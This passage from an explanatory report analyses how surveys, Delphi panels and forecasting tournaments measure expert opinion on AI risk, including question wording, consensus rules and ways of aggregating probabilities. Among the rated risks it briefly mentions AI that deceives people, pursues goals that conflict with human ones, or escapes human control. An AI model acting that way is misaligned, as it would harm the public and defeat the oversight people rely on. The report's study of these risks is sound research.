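O'Donovan's team used the first of these groupings in their discussion but reported existential risk mainly as a single category. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who compares 25% with 3% is comparing a group of four categories with just one.

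Coders also have to distinguish similar categories. The team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, yet their example is a worry about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which many people would call malicious use. Their paper gives no figure for how often two coders working separately would have chosen the same codes. Organisers can measure this by having two people code the same few hundred answers. They can also publish the answers without names so others can try different groupings.

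A closed list needs no coding, but it prompts respondents with harms they might not have thought of. The London team also offered a list of possible negative effects, taken from a survey of the British public. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% of the researchers chose misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% an increase in cybercrime. On the open question, which measures what researchers think of first rather than what they recognise on a list, the same researchers' answers mentioned misinformation only 8.8% of the time.

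### How wording changed the answers in the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts assigned the three versions of its extinction question at random, so differences in the answers must come from the wording or from chance. The sample sizes and the shares in the last column come from Grace and colleagues, and the averages come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the first three rows, "extinction" means "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

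| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of machines that outdo humans at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

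Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. But the doubling exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about losing control. That difference was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

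The low mean in the last row is also odd, because respondents to that question assumed that machines better than humans at everything would exist, which should, if anything, make a catastrophe more likely. But they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so each point they gave to catastrophe had to come from another. Some may also have counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad".

None of these questions measures the chance of extinction alone. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's future, and some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, leaves out disempowerment. The article describes AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, which is closest to the version of the question with a median of 10%.

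Wording had a larger effect on dates. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of all tasks by 2047 and of all occupations by 2116, although the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. The first date falls within the working lives of people now starting work and the second within their grandchildren's, so a labour ministry's plans would depend on which one it used.

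The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Two differences in how the questions were asked may help explain it. Before answering, people asked about occupations had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

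The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years. The first method put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

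This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The organisers used the same mix of wordings in both years, so the change over time is still informative, and trends in a series like this are more reliable than any single date.

Some wording changes have no visible effect. For half the respondents, Grace's team added work on biased AI to the examples of "AI safety research". Both halves gave similar answers about how much priority such research should have, and overall 70% wanted it to have more.

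### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan's team object to the whole approach of the AI Impacts survey. They say it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions shed "very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers". They also complain that it leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar objections from AI researchers to how the questions were framed. It also reported concerns about funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity.

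The London team prefer surveys in which scientists reflect on their own field, such as a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025). It received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students and 67% from people working mainly in academia. According to The Decoder, 53% of respondents were from North America. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

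Wording also affects the answers to reflective questions. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Someone who expects AGI to need new methods could belong to both the 76% and the 51%. The London team also left AGI undefined, so some of their respondents may have disagreed about what the term means rather than about what will happen. In another question, 77% of the association's respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, and 23% preferred the reverse. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that people who wanted both could not say so.

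Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had answered many of these objections in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which the London paper cites. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons to collect them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. Second, any government decision to speed up or regulate a technology already rests on someone's estimate of the benefits and harms, and Grace would rather have the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few. On funding, Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please any one funder.

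Grace also considers whether people who write 5% mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by other researchers, college graduates' estimates of the risk fell by a factor of nearly a million when the organisers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave far more than 5%. This is a good argument that the answers are not careless mistakes, but it doesn't show that AI researchers would give the same numbers after seeing the examples. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents. AI Impacts could test this by showing the examples to a random half of its next sample.

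The complaint about diversity is overstated. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents could also add their own scenario to the list of 11, and 115 did.

The London team's doubts about how much respondents know are better supported. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 9% for people who had thought about it a lot. Grace reasonably takes the 5% as further evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the headline result. But the questionnaire explained "very little" as "I can't remember thinking about this", so someone who chose that answer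 and then gave 5% probably formed the opinion on the spot.

A regulator needs a probability, even a rough one, to compare a risk with a limit it has set. An open question is more informative when the regulator is deciding which harms to study first. Asking the same people both questions would show how often those who give a high probability of catastrophe also name it as their main worry.

### A checklist for the questionnaire

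Before sending out a questionnaire on AI risk, the organisers should settle six points.

- Give a time horizon, and preferably two. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median for extinction at 5%, perhaps because respondents expect most of the danger within a century, or perhaps because they overlooked the phrase. People do respond to horizons that they see side by side. When AI Impacts asked how likely a dramatic speed-up in technology was within two years of machines outdoing humans at every task, and within thirty, the medians were 20% and 80%.

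- State the threshold of harm as something countable, such as a number of deaths. If extinction and permanent disempowerment both matter, ask about them separately. Words like "catastrophic" and "existential" leave each respondent to set a private threshold.

- Say what respondents should assume about policy. The AI Impacts extinction questions do not mention regulation, so one person may answer 5% in the belief that governments will act, and another in the belief that they won't. Organisers of a Harvard University event reused one of these questions, adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of a blank space. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely reasons, including the self-selected audience, the new word and two years of progress in AI. With so many changes at once,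 nobody can tell how much the word contributed.

- Choose between open and closed answers according to the purpose. An open question suits a search for neglected harms, and a closed one suits comparisons between groups or years. If the questionnaire has both, put the open question first, so that the list can't suggest the answer.

- Offer "don't know", and report how many people choose it. In the introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers asked for "current best guesses", which produces more numbers but can hide ignorance. Leaving out the "don't know" answers can also change a comparison. In the London survey, 47% of academic researchers wanted AI companies to train their models only on material whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public in an earlier poll. But 25% of the public had answered "don't know",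 against 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share was about half in both groups.

- Test the questions in pilot interviews. AI Impacts had people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. Some problems got through anyway. In 2023, 206 respondents gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away, which is impossible. The best time to test is before the first round of a series, because later organisers may keep a mistake for the sake of comparison. An early AI Impacts questionnaire asked about 40 years in one place where the other questions had 50, and the 2023 version still did.

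## Running a Delphi study and measuring agreement

In a Delphi study, participants see how others answered and why, so someone who misread a question can notice the mistake, which they wouldn't in an ordinary survey, and correct it in the next round. The disagreement left at the end should then be about AI rather than about the questionnaire. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Their best-known finding is that, for 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more. This finding is easy to misread, so the study is worth following step by step.

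### The panel, the funder and the authors

The organisers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, invited some of the panellists and let others nominate themselves. Nearly all the participants (269) had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations. Only 12 worked in government and nine at companies building the most advanced AI. Two of the 211 who gave their region were from Africa, and three were from Latin America and the Caribbean.

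The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and employs two of the paper's authors. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank reviewed the design but had no say in how they collected or analysed the answers or presented the results. The panel named finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, a finding of interest to a bank, but the data are public, so anyone can check it.

The paper has 188 authors. Five of them ran the study, and many of the others were panellists. Co-authorship is a reasonable reward for hours of unpaid rating, but it means that many of the people best qualified to criticise the study are its co-authors. They include Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the first-named author of the national-security survey described earlier. The organisers declare no competing interests and note that they collected answers anonymously and reported only totals. This makes it hard for one person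 to promote an employer's interests, but it can't correct a leaning that most of the panel shares.

### 24 risks and 100 points

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 people claimed expertise, so attributing the weapons estimate to "272 experts" makes the group sound about three times as large as it was. Specialists know more about their subject, but many chose it because it worried them, and Saeri and colleagues accept that this may have raised the estimates.

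For each risk, every rater spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The organisers described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
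| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million casualties | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Suppose one expert gives the five levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points, which means a 20% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying each level by its share of the points and adding the results gives a mean severity of 3.5. A second expert, who splits the points equally between levels 3 and 4, also has a mean severity of 3.5 but sees no chance of catastrophe. A ranking by mean severity can therefore differ from a ranking by the chance of the worst outcome.

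The experts did this twice for each risk. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The organisers kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would skew the answers. They acknowledge that, as a result, one expert may have imagined better software testing and another a new regulator. One panellist objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on safety at a nuclear plant.

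### Three rounds

In September, the panellists gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons, with no names attached, and could change their answers. They repeated this step in November.

Two details of the procedure could have affected the results. To save time, the organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which made keeping an answer easier than reconsidering it. An unchanged rating may reflect either conviction or a wish to save time. The organisers also used a language model to summarise the experts' comments and placed the summaries above the comments. One panellist quoted a line from the summary on AI pursuing its own goals to dispute it, so at least one person read that summary closely. A slanted summary could have moved ratings. Organisers of a future study could test this by randomly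 splitting the panel in half and giving each half summaries by a different writer.

Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good rate for such a long questionnaire, but drop-out can create apparent agreement. Suppose 60 of 100 experts rate a sector 5 and the other 40 rate it 3. If 15 of the 40 tire of being in the minority and leave, the share choosing 5 rises from 60% to 71%, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can look for this effect by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

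### What the panel estimated

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI that can, for example, deceive people or help design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own behaviour or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

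| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | At least 5% |

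Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistakenly presents its five risks as the most likely catastrophes. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) both had a higher estimated chance of catastrophe than false information, but a lower mean severity.

The organisers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the panel's answers, allowing repeats, and averaging each sample. Each interval contains the middle 95% of those averages. It indicates how much the result might change with another group of similar experts, but it doesn't account for self-selection or for errors that the whole panel shares. The intervals for the first two risks overlap almost completely, so the study can't establish which risk the experts consider more likely.

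The width of the intervals also indicates how much the experts disagreed. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of about 27 percentage points. Nobody can answer below zero, so a spread that large around a mean of 21.5% requires some answers far above the mean, and the median was probably lower. Saeri and colleagues confirm that their experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe.

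Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). AI with conflicting goals fell to 9%, but a two-point difference is too small to justify treating it differently from inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference level for comparison, not an objective threshold. All 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The severity scale had no category for one of them, harm to AI systems themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn against relying on the ratings for that risk.

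The panel also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. For most risks, AI users and members of the public affected by AI had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) had a median responsibility of 4 or 5. Companies that supply computing power and data had the lowest vulnerability ratings, usually a median of 2. The panel judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed of 14 sectors.

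Some news reports confused an average probability with a share of people. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) claims that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the study didn't measure that share. A mean of about 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or one in which a fifth are certain of catastrophe and the rest are certain there will be none.

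### Why $100 billion is easier to reach than a million deaths

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Axios began its article with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and didn't mention the financial and intangible criteria until later.

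Financial loss is by far the easiest way to reach the catastrophic level. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, or roughly 0.02% of the world's economic output. One panellist calculated that the loss would reach that level if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, even if society as a whole did well. A million deaths would take something like a pandemic or a major war. Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equivalent also implies that one death is equivalent to $100,000, a small fraction of the value that regulators in rich countries usually put on preventing one.

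The organisers knew that the financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm was a problem. Their first draft set it at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the questionnaire thought this too low, since some of the listed risks already cause more damage than that every year. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap, because a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues also concede that the intangible harms may not be equal in severity to the others, and that the harm from a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million.

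The scale also didn't specify which losses to count. A panellist who rated cyberattacks wrote that those involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would make a catastrophe by 2030 almost certain. Another expert might count only a single attack that costs $100 billion and say 2%. The average would be about 51%, which doesn't estimate the probability of either outcome. A third panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that would not have happened without AI. Vasco Grilo raised a similar question in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary posted by Slattery (2026), one of the organisers. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, AI might simply have become part of activities that were already dangerous.

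The estimates still have some value, since an expert who expects AI to help someone make a biological weapon may well have had deaths in mind. But the published figures don't separate deaths from financial losses, so they can't support a claim about either one alone. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. That comparison would be much stronger if the survey had measured deaths separately, as a future one easily could.

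### Why the 18 figures cannot be added

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding the probabilities gives 180%, which is impossible. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are connected.

If the 18 catastrophes are independent, so that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of avoiding each is 0.9 and the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15. That leaves an 85% chance of at least one. If the 18 always occur together, for instance because they are different descriptions of the same event, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they form three independent groups of six, and the six in each group always occur together, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

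The panel did not estimate this joint probability, and Saeri and colleagues say the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some of the categories overlap by design. An AI system that helps terrorists make a virus belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could cause either. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers advise against combining the figures into one. In the University of Queensland's announcement, Michael Noetel, another of the organisers, was careful to speak of "at least a 10 per cent chance" of one of the three kinds of catastrophe.

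A government that wants to know the overall chance has to ask for it directly: "What is the chance that at least one of these outcomes occurs by 2030?" Also asking the same experts about each outcome separately would show whether their answers are consistent, since the overall chance can't be lower than the chance of any single outcome.

### When experts count as agreeing

For vulnerability and responsibility, the organisers defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. They did not apply a consensus criterion to the severity estimates, because experts had spread their points over several levels instead of choosing one.

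Here are two invented sets of 20 ratings.

| Rating | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |
| Within one point of the median | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| On the median | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Consensus? | Yes | No |

Set A passes although one expert disagrees strongly with the rest. Everyone in Set B is within one point of the median, but the set fails because too few people chose the median itself.

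Set B would pass under a slightly different rule that also appears in the paper. The methods section requires more than 60% on the median, but a supplement on design decisions gives the threshold as more than 50%, and the captions that mark the consensus results include only the 90% condition. Saeri and colleagues should clarify which rule they used. Organisers of other studies can avoid the problem by publishing the rule before the first round, which also prevents them from choosing one that suits the results.

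### Agreement at the ends of the scale

Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Among actor-risk pairs with a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% met the criterion for consensus, compared with 14% of pairs with a median of 3, the middle of the scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's results page, describes a similar pattern for sectors and attributes the disagreement about those in the middle to uncertainty about how AI adoption will affect them.

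A scale that stops at 5 could produce this pattern on its own. For example, experts' real opinions might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, with each expert ticking the nearest available number. If the curve is centred on 3, about 38% tick 3 and 87% tick a number within one point of it, so the group fails both conditions. If the same curve is centred on 5, everyone who would have gone higher has to tick 5. About 69% then tick 5 and 93% tick 4 or 5, so the group passes even though the experts disagree as much as before.

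Under these assumptions, the test for agreement allows about twice as much spread at the top of the scale as in the middle. A group centred on 5 passes with a standard deviation of up to about 1.17 points, but a group centred on 3 passes only below about 0.59.

Division among experts also pushes medians towards the middle of the scale. If nine experts rate an actor's vulnerability 1, nine rate it 5 and two rate it 3, the median is 3, although only two of the twenty consider the actor moderately vulnerable.

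The experts may still agree more about extreme cases, since it is easier to see that the public is exposed to false information than to judge how exposed a construction firm is. But the gap between 81% and 14% is weak evidence for this until someone compares it with the gap the scale would create anyway.

### Measuring agreement on a ranking

A regulator with a limited budget may care more about whether experts put the risks in the same order than about whether they give a risk a 4 or a 5. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*, measures how closely the experts' rankings agree. It runs from 0, when the rankings show no common order, to 1, when they are all identical.

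Suppose three experts rank four risks, with 1 for the most serious.

| Risk | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fraud | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Job losses | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Toxic content | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average sum is 7.5. If the experts had no common order, all four sums would be close to that, and the more they agree, the further apart the sums will be. Let *S* be the total of the squared differences from the average, *m* the number of experts and *n* the number of risks. Then:

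*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *S* is 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35, so *W* = 420 / 540, or 0.78. The experts largely agree on the order, mainly because all three put toxic content last.

*W* compares only rankings, so it can show perfect agreement between an expert who thinks all four risks are trivial and one who thinks they are all disastrous. The basic formula also needs everyone to rank the same items. Saeri and colleagues let panellists rate only their own subjects, so an analyst could calculate *W* only for groups of experts who had rated the same risks.

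### Better reasons or social pressure

Neither Kendall's *W* nor the percentage of experts who chose the median can show whether experts moved closer because of a good argument or because they saw a chart in which nobody else shared their answer. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's name from swaying the panel, but experts can still be influenced by seeing what the majority answered.

The written comments show some panellists responding to reasons. One raised the rating of schools and universities from minimally to highly vulnerable after reading others' comments, and added new reasons, such as AI tools combining pupils' data across platforms. Others kept their ratings. One, who considered every actor at least highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Another raised several ratings even though most experts had given low ones. These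 comments show that some panellists thought independently, but the organisers selected them to illustrate different arguments, so they aren't evidence of how common this was.

A stronger test would split the panel at random and show one half only the chart of ratings and the other half only the written reasons. If the first half converged as much as the second, the reasons would have added little. Organisers can also compare the group's final ratings with its initial ones. If ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, they have drawn in towards the original median, as you would expect from conformity. If they become 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the median itself has risen, and a persuasive argument is a likelier explanation.

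The experts agreed when rating risks on the scales, but not when choosing priorities. The organisers asked the whole panel to choose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%, so the top risk's share was little more than twice what chance would produce. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th by severity, partly because only self-declared specialists rated severity, while everyone could choose any risk as a top concern.

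This panel therefore has no agreed answer for a minister who asks which AI risk to deal with first. The experts agreed much more on which groups are most exposed.

### Disagreement about facts and about duties

Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to what, and disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. More data would not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for harm caused by interacting AI agents, because that depends on how much weight people give to distant causes and where they think the law should place liability. Disagreement about severity was widest for risks with no comparable past events, such as AI pursuing its own goals. The severity of these risks is an empirical question, but the evidence may arrive too late to be useful.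 Forecasting tournaments, which the next section covers, have the same difficulty.

The distinction is useful, but the questionnaire blurred it by asking for a single rating of responsibility, which it defined as a mixture of obligation (who should take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). Only obligation is clearly normative. Two experts who agree that a cloud provider could prevent an attack would give different ratings if they disagree about whether it has a duty to. So would two experts who agree about the duty but disagree about the provider's technical abilities.

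Some disputes were about what "responsible" and "vulnerable" meant. One panellist rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they punish. That panellist wanted governments to make others act, and many who rated governments "highly responsible" wanted much the same. Another argued that users are not vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, because developers are the ones exposed to the attack even if users suffer the harm. Three rounds of comments did not clear up these misunderstandings.

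A ministry that repeats the study should ask about obligation, capability and causal influence separately. If experts agree that cloud providers can stop a certain kind of attack but disagree about whether providers should be required to, the ministry can rely on the experts for the first question and leave the second to elected politicians.

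## Combining forecasts and checking them against events

The Delphi panel's estimate of a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is a mean, and the median was probably lower. There are different ways to combine many experts' probabilities into one number, and when opinions differ as widely as they do on AI, the choice of method can change the result severalfold.

### Turning many probabilities into one

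Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.6% and the median is 2%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 2.9%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance is 0.1/0.9, or odds of 0.111. The method multiplies the odds of all *n* experts and takes the *n*th root:

combined odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

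Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0297, and dividing that by 1.0297 gives a probability of 2.9%.

The three methods react differently when one expert changes an answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 2% | 2.9% |
| The highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 12.6% | 2% | 0.7% |

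The mean suits a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Another advantage is that if every expert divides 100% among several outcomes, the means add up to 100%, but the medians may not. However, a single large answer can dominate the mean. The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the 12.6 percentage points.

A single answer has little effect on the median, however extreme it is. This limits the harm from a careless answer, but it also means the median barely changes when only one expert has noticed a real danger.

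The geometric mean of odds reflects the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which barely affects the mean. It also handles new evidence consistently. If an incident doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too, and the 2.9% becomes 5.6%, whether the organisers ask everyone again or adjust the published figure. With the mean, asking again would give 18.2%, and adjusting the published figure would give 22.4%. However, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and people who type 0 seldom mean that something is impossible. Organisers have to replace zeros with a small number, and the number they pick affects the result.

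All three methods can fail when experts know different things. Suppose two experts both start with an estimate of 1%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises it to 10%. All three methods give 10%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so someone who had both would estimate 55%. Organisers therefore need to know how much of their experts' evidence is shared.

A single figure can't show that one expert in the example puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and another puts it at 0.1%. A report should include all the answers, or at least their 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

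### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest current attempt to collect forecasts about AI that people can later check. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, started it in June 2025 and plans to send the panel questions every month for three years. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments first identified superforecasters.

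The panel's launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute looked for prominent people, and the policy organisations with the most members on the panel are mostly American. LEAP is therefore better evidence of what prominent specialists in the United States expect than of what AI experts worldwide do.

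Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to match the US population, answer the same questions as the experts. Comparing the experts' answers with the superforecasters' shows whether skill at forecasting leads to different answers from knowledge of AI, and comparing them with the public's shows whether expertise makes any difference.

In the first three monthly rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts. Superforecasters gave much the same answers as experts in 69% and expected less progress in 26%. The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI and company staff's reputation for overselling it. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Experts disagree mainly with others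 in their own profession. The launch paper attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which can be seen in a published median.

Because LEAP keeps the same members, it can also measure how people change their minds. A change between separate surveys might only mean that different people replied. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 for the second time in nine months, using a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

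### The risk forecasts of May and June 2026

LEAP's ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026) was about harm. One question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity (today, over 800 million people) within five years. The experts answered with and without assuming a pace of AI progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The table combines medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and its later *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

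| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says that rapid progress makes such a catastrophe about five times as likely. That is true of the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the forecasts for 2030 make it more than 12 times as likely. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity.

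The experts' estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is far below those in the Delphi study, whose panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Much of the gap comes from the Delphi panel's lower threshold for catastrophe, which was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

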